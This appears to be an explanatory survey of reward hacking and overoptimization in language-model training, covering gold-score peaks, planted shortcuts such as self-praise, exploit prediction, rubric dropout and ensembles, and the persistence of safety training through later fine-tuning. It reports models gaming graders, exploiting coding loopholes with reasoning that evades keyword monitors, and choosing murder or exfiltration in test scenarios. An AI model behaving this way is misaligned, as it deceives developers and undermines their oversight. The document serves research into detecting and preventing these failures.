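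## Reward that rises while quality falls

A flawed grader can pass the comparison with random rewards, because a model that exploits the flaw gains more from the grader than from random numbers. A developer needs a gold score to detect the flaw. In many runs the proxy reward and the gold score rise together at first. Later the gold score falls while the proxy reward keeps climbing, so the training curve doesn't show the decline.

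### How training finds the errors in a reward model

A reward model learns from pairs of answers in which somebody has marked the better one. Developers test it on a fixed set of other pairs and report how often it scores the better answer higher.

Suppose a reward model's only fault is that it always prefers an answer that ends by assuring the reader that everything above is complete and accurate. When both answers in a pair have this assurance, or neither does, the reward model picks the better one 90 per cent of the time. The starting model adds the assurance to 1 answer in 100, so exactly one answer has it in about 2 per cent of test pairs. The assurance is unrelated to quality, so the reward model is right on half of those pairs by chance. Its overall accuracy is therefore 89.2 per cent, which wouldn't reveal the fault.

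During RL, whenever some answers in a group have the assurance, they get the highest rewards, and the update makes the assurance more common. Once half of the model's answers have it, only one answer has it in half of all new pairs, and the reward model's accuracy on them is

$$0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.5=0.70$$

The reward model hasn't changed and would still score 89.2 per cent on the fixed test. But that test contains answers from the starting model, which differ from those the reward model now evaluates. To find out whether the reward model is still accurate, a developer needs to test it on new pairs of answers from the current checkpoint.

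The same fault can do damage without any training. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes $n$ answers and the software returns the one with the highest reward. If 1 per cent of answers contain the assurance, a set of 100 will include at least one such answer in $1-0.99^{100}$, or 63 per cent, of cases. In those cases the software returns an answer with the assurance, because the reward model scores it highest.

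### A gold score from a larger model

Researchers had noticed this problem for years but had rarely measured it carefully, because detecting small changes in quality takes many human comparisons. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a reward model of 6 billion weights and treated its score, the gold score, as the true measure of quality. They used this gold model to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion weights, on 90,000 of the comparisons. They then used RL to train a language model with 1.2 billion weights against each proxy, and scored its answers with both the proxy and the gold model. The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

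They measured how far each model had moved from its starting point by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the same quantity that the KL penalty in RL uses:

$$\mathrm{KL}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the trained model and $\pi_0$ is the starting model. The KL is the average, over answers sampled from the trained model, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each answer has become. If an answer has 200 tokens, a KL of 20 is 0.1 per token, so a typical token has become about 10 per cent more probable.

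For small changes, KL grows with the square of the change. Shifting a coin's probability of heads from 0.5 to 0.6 gives a KL of 0.020, and shifting it to 0.7, twice as far, gives 0.082, about four times as much. Gao and colleagues therefore used the square root, $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, as their measure of distance. They found that the gold score in RL followed

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

where $R$ is the change from the starting score, $\alpha$ describes the early benefit of training and $\beta$ how quickly the benefit wears off. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, while one value of $\alpha$ fitted all sizes.

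The researchers chose this formula because it fitted better than the others they tried. It can't be right at the start of training, where it implies an infinitely steep rise. For best-of-n sampling they used $R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d)$. They chose this version after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, then used it to predict the gold score for up to 60,000, and the prediction held.

A fixed preference test was still informative. They found weak evidence that reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons were about equally robust to best-of-1,000 sampling, regardless of size. A poor result is therefore a good reason to reject a reward model, but a good result doesn't show how far training can safely go.

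### Where the gold score peaks

The gold score peaks where its derivative is zero:

$$R'(d)=\alpha-\beta\log d-\beta=0,\qquad d_{\text{peak}}=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$$

Substituting this into the formula gives a peak score of $\beta d_{\text{peak}}$. The score returns to its starting value when $\alpha=\beta\log d$, or $d_{\text{return}}=e^{\alpha/\beta}$. This distance is $e$ (about 2.72) times the distance at the peak, so the KL is $e^2$ (about 7.4) times as large.

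With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.4$, the gold score peaks at $d=e^{1.5}=4.48$, where KL is $e^3$, or about 20, and the score is 1.79 above its start. It falls back to its starting value at $d=e^{2.5}=12.2$, where KL is $e^5$, or about 148.

| KL from the starting model | Distance $d$ | Change in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | +1.00 |
| 9 | 3.0 | +1.68 |
| 20 | 4.5 | +1.79 |
| 50 | 7.1 | +1.54 |
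| 100 | 10.0 | +0.79 |
| 148 | 12.2 | 0.00 |
| 200 | 14.1 | −0.84 |

By a KL of 148, training has produced a much better model and then lost the whole gain. If the run ends there, a developer who compares only the start and end will see no change and may conclude that the training did nothing. If the run ends at a KL of 50, the same comparison shows a gain of 1.54 but doesn't show that the model is already past its best and will get worse with more training.

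Without a KL penalty, Gao and colleagues found that KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. A run that had lost its whole gain by step 1,000 would therefore have peaked at about step $1{,}000/e$, or 370. Even one gold score near the middle of such a run would show most of the peak gain, which scores from only the start and end would miss.

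A KL of 20 isn't a safe limit for other runs, because the peak is very sensitive to the reward model. Lowering $\beta$ from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from a KL of 20 to 106 and raises its height from 1.79 to 3.09. The limit also depends on the method. In these experiments, RL moved much further from the starting model than best-of-n sampling did for the same improvement.

### A rubric that stops measuring quality

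Many developers now use a language model to grade answers against a rubric, a list of criteria such as "mentions when to see a doctor". The reward is the weighted share of the criteria that the grader judges the answer to meet. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen3 model with 8 billion weights this way on medical questions. Every 20 steps, they tested it on 1,000 questions from a different collection, HealthBench-Hard. The model that supplied the training reward graded these answers, and so did a stronger model, made by another company and about 20 times as expensive.

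Both scores rose until about step 240, when the gold score peaked at 31.2 per cent. It then declined, averaging 28.2 per cent between steps 400 and 600, while the proxy score rose to 72 per cent. At step 600, the two graders disagreed on 44 per cent of all criteria. On 41.5 per cent, the training grader accepted the answer and the gold grader rejected it, while the reverse happened on 2.5 per cent.

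The 3-point decline is less certain than the growing gap between the two scores. It comes from a single run and is measured from the highest of about 30 scores, so selection bias makes it look larger than it was. The decline is clearer in a second run, on science questions, where the gold score fell by 21.5 points, from 67.5 to about 46 per cent. Late in that run, the answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every answer reached the length limit.

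### Rewarding agreement instead of correctness

A proxy can also come from the model itself. In majority-vote training, which doesn't require anyone to supply correct answers, the model answers each question many times and the software rewards the answers that match the most common one.

Suppose the model gives the correct answer to one question 60 per cent of the time. With enough attempts, the majority vote is almost always correct, and training on it works as well as training on the real answer. On a harder question, the model is right 30 per cent of the time but gives the same wrong answer 45 per cent of the time. The vote then usually picks the wrong answer, and training makes that answer more common. The reward rises in both cases because the model's attempts agree more often. A model that answered 7 to every question would give the same answer on every attempt and earn the full reward.

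In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) compared majority voting with several other rewards that come from a model's own answers or confidence. All of them produced early gains followed by a collapse. They attribute this to the way all these rewards strengthen whatever the model already prefers, which helps when the model's confident answers tend to be correct and does harm when they don't. The timing of the collapse depended more on the starting model than on the details of the method.

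On small, specialised sets of questions, however, training avoided the collapse even when all of the model's initial preferences were wrong. Rewards based on agreement may therefore be useful for a short, narrow run, but early success is poor evidence that a longer run will work.

### Why an imperfect proxy need not produce a peak

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that a proxy can score every answer wrongly and still be harmless. If it gives each answer ten points too many, it still ranks the answers correctly, so choosing the highest-rated one can't systematically lower quality.

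Random errors don't produce a peak either, under simple assumptions. Let the proxy be the true quality $X$ plus an independent error $Z$, with both following a bell curve around zero. Among answers with proxy score $x$, the average quality is

$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid X+Z=x]=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}\,x$$

This is the same shrinkage that reduces the lead of the best-scoring checkpoint. If the two variances are equal, answers with a proxy score of 2 have an average quality of 1, and those with a score of 4 average 2. Half of the apparent improvement is false, but quality never falls. Gao and colleagues conclude that the declines they observed must come from another cause or from errors with a different distribution.

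They think the main cause is that training moves the model towards answers unlike those used to train the reward model. For example, a reward model trained only on answers of 50 to 300 words, where the longer ones were usually better, may give its highest scores to answers of 2,000 words. Training first lengthens answers that were too short, then makes them far too long. Quality peaks when a fault in the reward model is harmless or useful at first and becomes harmful as the model exploits it further.

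Other faults produce different quality curves. Wahi cites work by Khalaf and colleagues on choosing among several answers, which found that quality can rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. Quality can also stay level, as in a commercial system that Wahi describes. A revised prompt raised the share of explanations that an automated judge approved from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent. The prompt had made the system use words that the judge scored highly, but the system identified defects no more precisely than before. This was reward hacking without a fall in quality, so a developer who looks only for a peak in the gold score would miss it.

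### Dating the onset

If a developer knows when reward hacking began, they can go back to a checkpoint from before it. This is especially important because hacking can lead to harmful behaviour beyond the training task. In an ordinary run, it is hard to tell when hacking began because nobody knows in advance what shortcut the model will find.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by planting the shortcut themselves. In their test environment, CHERRL, one grader scores the answer against a rubric, and a second looks for a chosen feature, such as self-praise. An answer with the feature gets a bonus of 0.5:

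$$\text{proxy reward}=\text{clean reward}+0.5\,b$$

where $b$ is 1 if the second grader finds the feature and 0 if it doesn't. They trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights on two collections of tasks, VerInstruct for following instructions and HealthBench for medical advice. On each, they tried four features: particular words, kind closing phrases, self-praise and a fixed format.

They dated the onset from two measurements at each step, both averaged over five neighbouring steps. The reward gap is the average difference between the proxy and clean rewards, and shortcut prevalence is the percentage of the highest-scoring answers that contain the shortcut. The onset is the first step at which both measurements reach their thresholds. The researchers tried all 12 combinations of three gap thresholds (0.08, 0.10 and 0.12) and four prevalence thresholds (15, 20, 25 and 30 per cent), and reported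 the most common onset step along with the range.

| Tasks and planted feature | Onset (step) | Range over the 12 combinations |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, kind closing phrases | 68 | 68–79 |
| HealthBench, particular words | 91 | 91–95 |
| VerInstruct, particular words | 116 | 115–161 |
| VerInstruct, fixed format | 301 | 301–443 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 460–466 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | 478–492 |

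The other two runs, one with kind phrases on VerInstruct and one with a fixed format on HealthBench, showed no hacking, though it might have appeared with more training. A developer who stopped all eight runs at step 50 would have found no problem in any of them.

The shortcut spread sooner in runs where it already tended to appear in good answers. In the first 60 steps of the HealthBench run with kind phrases, the odds of the shortcut appearing were about the same in successful and unsuccessful answers (an odds ratio of 1.02). In the VerInstruct run with self-praise, the odds were only about half as high in successful answers as in unsuccessful ones (0.53). A shortcut that accompanies good answers may spread because training rewards those answers anyway. The pattern is clear, but it comes from only six runs.

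The format run shows why a range is more informative than a single date. Its shortcut spread so slowly that the strictest thresholds put the onset 142 steps later than the loosest. A language model given the training logs, without the clean reward or any hint about the shortcut, dated the other five onsets to within 16 steps. Its answer for the format run was 82 steps off the reported date but still inside the range.

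These onsets mark when the shortcut spread, which may not be when quality fell. Because the bonus is always 0.5, a gap of 0.10 means that a fifth of the answers contain the feature. Neither measurement requires the clean reward to fall. On HealthBench, the starting model scored 42.8. Ordinary training raised this to 47.4, training with the planted words raised it to 44.4, and training with planted self-praise lowered it to 36.1. Comparing only the start and end of training with the planted words would therefore have shown a small gain, even though the model scored 3 points lower than it did with ordinary training.

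### Choosing a threshold

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) instead defines the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the model's answers involve it. In another study, the research group EleutherAI tried to predict which kinds of exploit would appear in more than 10 per cent of answers.

The choice of threshold matters even when everyone agrees on what counts as hacking. Suppose a shortcut begins in 1 per cent of answers and its odds double every 20 steps. It passes 10 per cent at step 69, 20 per cent at step 93 and 50 per cent at step 133, so three teams using these thresholds could date the start of hacking up to 64 steps apart. A low threshold is better for deciding which checkpoint to go back to, because the shortcut has been growing for a long time by the point it appears in half of the answers. A high threshold is better for comparing training methods,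 because chance is less likely to trigger it.

### Predicting the onset

SimHack predicts, before a run begins, when the model will start reward hacking. Deng and colleagues trained models on programming problems with known loopholes and recorded 325 runs. For each problem, their simulator tracks the probabilities that the model solves it, hacks it, or does something else. At each step, the simulator draws imaginary answers from these probabilities, then adjusts the probabilities as it learned to from real runs. It repeats the whole simulation many times to produce a range of possible onsets.

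The researchers fitted the simulator to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion weights, then used the simulator to predict the onset for a model with 4 billion under eight new training set-ups. The predicted typical onset was off by 11.3 per cent. Estimates from five real runs of each set-up were off by 23.5 per cent, but this gap reflects the wide variation in onset between repeated runs as much as the simulator's quality.

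When hacking took over depended on the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of attempts at each problem, as well as on how often the model hacked before training. Working from easy to hard problems made hacking worse, as did allowing more attempts. By choosing a better order, the researchers trained 96.6 per cent longer before hacking took over. But the simulator needs earlier runs on the same problems and a reliable detector for each hack, so it can't warn of a loophole that nobody has found.

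EleutherAI looked for warning signs while exploits were still very rare. The researchers gave the model the first few words of a line of reasoning that leads to an exploit and let it continue from there. If the model writes those words on its own once in a million attempts, and then exploits the problem a fifth of the time, that opening alone leads to one exploit in 5 million attempts. Adding the rates for many such openings gives an estimate of the overall exploit rate.

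The estimate was a poor measure of the rate. At the first checkpoint, the model exploited about 3 problems in 10,000, but the estimate was 3 in a billion, because most exploits came about in ways the estimate did not cover. At an early checkpoint, the reasoning in 62.5 per cent of successful exploits contained no words such as "cheat" or "bypass", so a monitor that looked for such words would have missed them.

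The trend in the estimates was more useful. Measured on early checkpoints only, it ranked all six cases that later passed 10 per cent above all ten that didn't. EleutherAI cautions that this task was too easy. The researchers used supervised fine-tuning on examples of exploits instead of RL, and eight of the ten negative cases came from models that had never trained on exploits. A fair test would require predicting which of several similar RL runs will go wrong.

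### Rubric dropout

Yang and colleagues tried to make rubrics harder to exploit by randomly dropping some of the criteria, typically 30 to 50 per cent, at each training step. They grade all answers to a question on the same remaining criteria, so the rewards stay comparable. A trick that satisfies a single criterion earns nothing when that criterion is dropped, while an answer that is good in many ways still scores well.

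Rubrics often contain overlapping criteria. If three criteria cover the same requirement and the software drops each independently with probability 0.5, all three disappear only 12.5 per cent of the time. A variant called block dropout groups similar criteria and drops them together, so the whole requirement disappears half the time.

The table gives average gold scores between steps 400 and 600 for the 8-billion-weight model, with the peaks in brackets.

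| Criteria dropped | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2 (31.2) | 50.4 (67.5) |
| About 30% | 29.2 (30.9) | 56.8 (69.4) |
| About 50% | 30.1 (31.5) | 57.4 (69.8) |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not prevent it. When the software dropped half of the science criteria, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. Dropping 60 per cent of the medical criteria, however, did slightly worse than dropping none.

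Nearly all of these results come from single runs, so they call for caution. In the one repeated setting, a model with 4 billion weights on medical questions, dropping half of the criteria gave 26.2 in the first run, 3.0 points above the run without dropout, but 23.1 in the second, which is no gain. Block dropout beat ordinary dropout by 2.8 points in one pair of runs in this setting and lost by 1.1 in the other. But across three model sizes, two subjects and two dropout rates, dropout raised the score in 11 of 12 comparisons and left it unchanged in the other. Dropout probably helps, and on science the gain may be substantial, but differences of one or two points between runs mean little here.

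Dropout hardly changed the peaks, so it doesn't replace measuring the gold score during training. On science, the run without dropout peaked at 67.5, ten points above the late average with dropout. Even allowing for selection bias, a developer who kept a checkpoint from near that peak would have done better than one who added dropout and trained to step 600. Dropout is most useful when the gold score is impractical to measure often, or when the developer might miss the peak.

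### Several reward models instead of one

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained an ensemble of five reward models on the same data with different seeds. They combined the models' scores in three ways: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement ($\lambda$ times the variance of the five scores).

Suppose the five models score one answer 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 7.0, because a fault in the last model makes it overrate this answer. All five score another answer 2.5.

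| Way of combining the scores | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Lowest score | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| Mean minus 0.5 times the variance | 1.0 | 2.5 |

The mean still rewards the exploit, while the other two favour the second answer.

Coste and colleagues followed the design of Gao and colleagues, with a gold model of 7 billion weights. In some experiments they reversed a quarter of the preference labels, because people often disagree about which answer is better. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers, using the ensemble's lowest score or its penalised mean prevented overoptimization. With reward models of 44 million weights, ensembles improved the final gold score by about 30 per cent with clean labels and 75 per cent with noisy ones. The plain mean still allowed overoptimization when the labels were noisy.

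Under RL, the ensembles reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it until the researchers added a small KL penalty (weight 0.01). A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which limited the improvement. In the earlier experiments by Gao and colleagues, a KL penalty did no more than stopping training sooner would have, though they warned that this might depend on their settings. Combining an ensemble with a small penalty looks more promising than using a penalty alone.

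An ensemble helps only where its members disagree. If all five learned from labels that favour long answers, they will all overrate long answers, and even the lowest of their scores will be too high. New preferences on the current model's answers can correct such shared errors. Gao and colleagues calculated the effect of using $k$ reward models in succession, each over an equal distance. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stayed the same, the final gold score would rise by $\beta d\log k$. In the worked example with a KL of 148, using two reward models would raise the gain from zero to 3.4, nearly twice the highest point that a single reward model could reach. They didn't test this, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ may change, but the calculation suggests that a fresh reward model helps more than a longer run with an old one.

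### When the gold judge is wrong

Gao and colleagues treated their gold model as correct by definition, which was reasonable for studying the gap between two measures. In practice, a gold score is another measurement and can also be wrong. People can reward the wrong thing too. The researchers mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball without actually grasping it.

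Yang and colleagues correctly argue that a constant error in the gold judge can't explain why its score falls while the proxy score rises, but they acknowledge that an error that changes along with the model could. Suppose the true quality of the answers stays at 60 per cent throughout a run, and the gold judge unfairly takes 20 points off any answer in a rigid template. If the share of such answers grows from 10 to 90 per cent, the gold score falls from 58 to 42 even though the answers are no worse.

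A gold judge can also share the training grader's weakness and so fail to detect hacking. CHERRL reports a possible case. After a model was trained on VerInstruct with planted self-praise, its score on IFBench, a strict instruction-following test, fell from 31.7 to 23.7. Its score on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares whole answers, went from 10.3 to 10.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the Arena-Hard judge rewarded the habits the model had picked up. A developer who used only Arena-Hard as the gold score would have seen no sign of harm.

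The most direct check is to have experts compare answers from the two checkpoints, the one where the gold score peaked and the last one. The developer collects an answer from each to 200 new questions, and the experts choose the better answer without knowing which checkpoint produced it. If they prefer the earlier checkpoint on 120 questions (60 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from about 53 to 67), the decline is probably real. If they split evenly but the gold score has dropped by 15 points, the developer should look for a fault in the gold judge before discarding the later model.

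## Whether a gain survives later training

Developers often train a model again after a training run ends. Each new run brings new data and often a new objective, so the model can lose an ability for reasons that didn't exist in the earlier run. The earlier run's scores can show answers lost during that run, but they can't show losses from later training.

### Measuring what remains

Dividing the points that remain by the points gained can overstate how much of a gain lasts. Suppose safety training raises a model's score from 40 to 60, and the score is 58 after later training. By this measure, 18 of the 20 points gained remain, or 90 per cent. But if the later training alone would have raised the score from 40 to 55, only 3 of those 18 points are due to the safety training.

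A better baseline is a model that has had only the later training. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, uses this baseline to measure how much of a gain in safety remains after training for helpfulness:

$$\text{persistence}=\frac{S_{\text{both}}-S_{\text{helpful}}}{S_{\text{safe}}-S_{\text{helpful}}}$$

Here $S_{\text{safe}}$ is the safety score after safety training alone, $S_{\text{helpful}}$ the score after helpfulness training alone, and $S_{\text{both}}$ the score after safety training followed by helpfulness training. In the invented example, persistence is $(58-55)/(60-55)$, or 60 per cent.

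Plaut tested four open models, with 7 to 14 billion weights, on ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which a model uses simulated tools. Many of the requests are legitimate but leave out something important. In one, the user asks the model to raise a patient's dose of a diabetes drug without saying by how much. Before safety training, one model guessed a dose and entered it in the patient's record. After the training, it asked the user for the dose.

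The training method was direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of attempts at the same task and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse one. Plaut trained each model on half of the tasks and tested it on the other half, with three random splits. Two language models scored safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. When one supplied the training scores, the other scored the tests, so that a model couldn't do well just by learning one judge's quirks.

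For Phi 4, the largest of the four, the average safety score was 2.66 after safety training, 1.55 after helpfulness training and 2.39 after both. Persistence was therefore

$$\frac{2.39-1.55}{2.66-1.55}=0.76$$

or 76 per cent. The average over the four models was 84 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 79 to 90. When Plaut used a stricter limit on how far training could move the model, the average was again 84 per cent, with an interval from 76 to 94. Individual models ranged from 64 to 105 per cent.

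Plaut had expected the opposite, because earlier studies of chat models found that even harmless further training can weaken safety. Safety may have lasted because the helpfulness training was too weak to change much. Plaut doubts this but hasn't ruled it out, and the published scores give it some support. With the looser limit, the four starting models averaged 2.2 for helpfulness both before and after helpfulness training alone. Safety training lowered the average to 1.48, and the helpfulness training that followed raised it only to 1.62. Training that raised helpfulness more might also have weakened safety more.

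In the reverse order, with helpfulness training first and safety training second, the persistence of helpfulness averaged only 11 per cent with the looser limit and 4 per cent with the stricter one. Helpfulness training had added nothing on average, so these figures mostly reflect how much helpfulness the models lost during safety training.

### Washing out an installed behaviour

Harmless later training can also remove most of a gain, as de la Fuente and Conmy found in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026). They started with two published versions of Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion weights. Both versions had been trained with SFT to answer in line with a philosophy of impermanence, which was meant to make the model less self-interested. One had first gone through midtraining, a stage between pretraining and later training, on documents about this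 philosophy.

The researchers measured the behaviour by how often the model chose murder or exfiltration (secretly copying something out of a system) in test scenarios that gave it the opportunity. The original model did so in roughly 40 to 46 per cent of cases. The version trained by SFT alone did so in about 10 per cent, but its score on GPQA-Diamond, the set of hard science questions, fell from the original model's 70 per cent to 46 per cent.

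De la Fuente and Conmy then gave both versions the same further SFT on general questions. As training went on, the science scores recovered and the bad behaviour returned. At its worst point, the version without midtraining had lost 88 per cent of the improvement in behaviour (a persistence of 12 per cent), while the midtrained version had lost 39 per cent (a persistence of 61 per cent).

A developer who checked only the science score would have concluded that the further training was repairing the model. The original model had written the answers used in that training, so learning from them probably made the model behave more like the original again, including its faults. This would explain both changes.

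The experiment used one run of each version, so the difference between 12 and 61 per cent is uncertain. Taking the worst of several checkpoints also exaggerates the loss, just as taking the best exaggerates a gain. The midtrained version had also received more training on the philosophy in total, so an equal amount of extra SFT might have protected the behaviour too.

The timing of the general training made a large difference in a related experiment. When the researchers mixed 2,956 of the original model's answers to general questions into the philosophy training from the start, the model scored 68.7 per cent on the science questions and behaved badly in 4 per cent of cases, averaged over three runs. In an older run, the model trained on the same kind of answers after the philosophy training. It scored 71.2 per cent on the science questions but behaved badly in 41 per cent of cases, about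 the same as the original model. The gap in bad behaviour is too large to dismiss, but its exact size isn't reliable because the older run differed in other ways too.

### Repeated solutions and fragile reasoning

Two models with the same score can also respond very differently to later training. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned*, Sheikh (2026) trained copies of a model with 9 billion weights on the model's own correct solutions to maths problems. One copy, the drilled model, was trained on 579 solutions about eight times each. Another was trained on 4,480 different solutions once each, in the same number of updates. Both then solved about 95 per cent of 221 new problems.

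Sheikh then trained both copies on everyday instructions unrelated to maths. The realistic version was one pass through 8,544 examples, or 267 updates. Two stress tests used 20 updates at three times the learning rate. One used the same kind of instructions, and the other rewarded short puzzle answers without any reasoning. The table gives the percentage of maths problems solved at each point.

| Model | Before later training | One pass of instructions | Instructions, high rate | Short answers, high rate |
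|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94.7 | 94.5 | 95.6 | 91.7 |
| Drilled | 95.4 | 86.0 | 59.3 | 22.5 |
| Each solution once | 94.6 | 94.8 | 94.7 | 94.8 |
| Drilled problems, new solutions | 94.6 | 95.0 | 94.9 | 94.2 |
| Sharpened | 93.1 | Not tested | 95.0 | 92.4 |

The drilled model was trained on fewer problems and with more repetition, so either difference could have caused the damage. The model in the fourth row was trained on the same problems just as often, but with a different correct solution each time. It was not damaged, so the damage came from repeating the same texts.

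Repetition also makes a model more confident in the words it already favours, which is called sharpening. To test whether sharpening was enough to cause the damage, Sheikh trained another model on solutions sampled at a low temperature, which sharpened it without repetition. This model moved about three quarters as far from the original as the drilled model had, but it wasn't fragile. So sharpening alone doesn't seem to be the cause, though it may become harmful beyond some level between those of the two models.

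A drilled model saved after about three passes was also unharmed in the stress tests. In two more training runs with new problems, the effect had the same direction but differed in size. In the high-rate instruction test, the extra loss from drilling ranged from 12.6 to 61.1 points across the sets of problems. Sheikh registered 70 predictions for these experiments in advance. Seventeen failed, but the main ones about drilling and new solutions held.

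Mixing some of the original solutions into the later training prevented most of the damage. In a gentler stage of 60 updates, the drilled model lost 13.1 points more than the model that saw each solution once. When the original solutions made up 6.25 per cent of each batch, the difference was only 1.1 points, which could be due to chance. Sheikh didn't try this in the harsher stages.

Plaut's formula doesn't work here because the original model could already solve these problems. If the baseline is the original model after the same instruction training, the drilled model's persistence would be $(86.0-94.5)/(95.4-94.5)$, or about −940 per cent. The model gained almost nothing from drilling and then lost some of the ability it had before. In a case like this, it is clearer to report the loss in points.

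### Suppressed or lost

A model may retain most of an ability it no longer shows. After the high-rate instruction training, none of Sheikh's models reasoned before answering, and each solved about a third of the problems or fewer. When Sheikh started the reasoning section for them, one model, which had seen each solution once, again solved 94.7 per cent. All the figures in the table come from tests with this help.

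The drilled model still did badly with this help, often stopping after a few lines or repeating itself. To find out whether it had lost the ability, Sheikh trained it briefly on new maths solutions and measured how much of its gap to the undrilled model closed:

$$R_k=1-\frac{\text{gap after } k \text{ updates}}{\text{gap before}}$$

The gap was initially 35.4 points. One update on 32 examples raised the drilled model's accuracy from 59.3 to 84.7 per cent, closing about 70 per cent of the gap. Five updates closed 98 per cent of it.

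Fast relearning is evidence that a skill survived only if a model that never had the skill would learn it more slowly. Suppose a model regains a skill in 5 updates. If a model that never had the skill needs 200, the first model probably still had most of it. If both need 5, the skill is easy to learn, and the fast recovery is not evidence that any of it survived.

Sheikh couldn't make that comparison, because the original model already had the ability. Instead, Sheikh trained the drilled model on answers to general chat questions, which showed it how to reason before answering but contained almost no maths. Twenty updates closed 98 per cent of the gap. Such training could hardly have retaught the maths, so the later stage must have suppressed the ability instead of erasing it. All of this training used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added weights.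 Recovery might be harder after training that changes every weight.

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) tracked suppression and loss separately in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*. They trained small models on an artificial language whose rules give several equivalent ways to write each symbol, much as English has several ways to say hello. They then trained the models further on text that used only some of these forms, typically half.

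The models soon stopped writing the missing forms, but could still process them correctly. To measure this, the researchers compared a model's internal activity after two texts that were identical except that one contained a missing form and the other its equivalent. The similarity stayed near 1, meaning that the model represented the two almost identically, and began to fall only after orders of magnitude more training steps than the forms took to disappear from the model's writing. At about the same time, the model became worse at using the missing forms to predict what came next.

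Their explanation is that a steady push changes the behaviour, while random errors in the updates slowly damage the representation, meaning the internal pattern that stands for a form's meaning. If every update pushes the same way, the distance moved after $t$ steps at a learning rate of $\eta$ is proportional to $\eta t$. Random errors partly cancel, so they move the weights a distance proportional only to $\eta\sqrt t$. The times needed to move a given distance are therefore

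$$t_{\text{suppress}}\propto\frac{1}{\eta},\qquad t_{\text{lose}}\propto\frac{1}{\eta^2}$$

Luo and colleagues found both relationships in their experiments. Suppose that suppressing an ability takes 100 steps and losing it takes 100,000. At a tenth of the learning rate, suppressing it would take 1,000 steps and losing it would take 10 million. A short stage at a low learning rate may therefore hide an ability without removing it. The researchers saw a similar delay in a model pretrained on two languages and then trained on only one, but they haven't shown that the same formulas apply to large language models.

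Whether an ability has been lost or only suppressed matters most to someone who plans to train the model again. A customer who uses the drilled model as it is gets poor reasoning either way. But if training a model not to do something harmful has only suppressed the ability, a little more training might bring it back.

### Gains from midtraining and pretraining

Developers usually follow midtraining with a long stage of SFT, so gains from midtraining are useful only if they survive that stage. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* compares midtrained models with otherwise identical ones after 33 billion and 100 billion tokens of SFT. The table gives the midtrained model's lead in percentage points. SWE-bench Multilingual and DeepSWE test programming, and BrowseComp tests web research.

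| Model and test | After short SFT | After long SFT |
|---|---|---|
| 30 billion weights, SWE-bench Verified | 0.8 | 3.8 |
| 30 billion weights, SWE-bench Multilingual | 8.2 | 3.7 |
| 120 billion weights, DeepSWE | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| 120 billion weights, BrowseComp | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 120 billion weights, SWE-bench Multilingual | 1.5 | −1.1 |

Longer SFT didn't consistently reduce the lead. Each comparison is a single run, and according to the study, differences of one or two points may be noise, but the larger leads suggest that some of the benefit survives. Persistence in the strict sense is impossible to calculate, because tests like these are unreliable before SFT teaches a model to act as an agent.

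A gain may be more likely to survive if the data from the earlier stage resembles the data from the later one. Most of the midtraining data was ordinary code and records of software projects, but a small share was transcripts of models using tools, which resemble the SFT data. When the researchers left those transcripts out, the smaller model's lead on SWE-bench Verified after long SFT was 0.8 points instead of 3.8.

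In the same study's RL test, the midtrained model kept its lead of about two points for 20 steps. It scored 63.2 per cent before RL and 63.0 per cent after, while the other model scored 61.2 and 60.4 per cent. Dividing the final lead by the initial one gives a persistence of 130 per cent, but that figure is almost all noise. The RL also changed both models very little, so it was a mild test of whether the lead would last. The researchers say that 20 steps are too few to measure a gain from RL.

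An effect from pretraining also has to survive post-training. In *Alignment Pretraining*, published in 2026, Tice and colleagues varied how much of the pretraining text described AI systems behaving well or badly. This changed how the models behaved, and post-training weakened the effect but didn't eliminate it. A measurement straight after pretraining would therefore have overstated the effect on the finished model.

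### Why the results differ

The results don't follow a simple pattern by length or by type of later training.

| Study | Earlier gain or ability | Later training | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaut | Safer use of tools | DPO for helpfulness, about 5,000 to 6,500 pairs | 84% of the gain |
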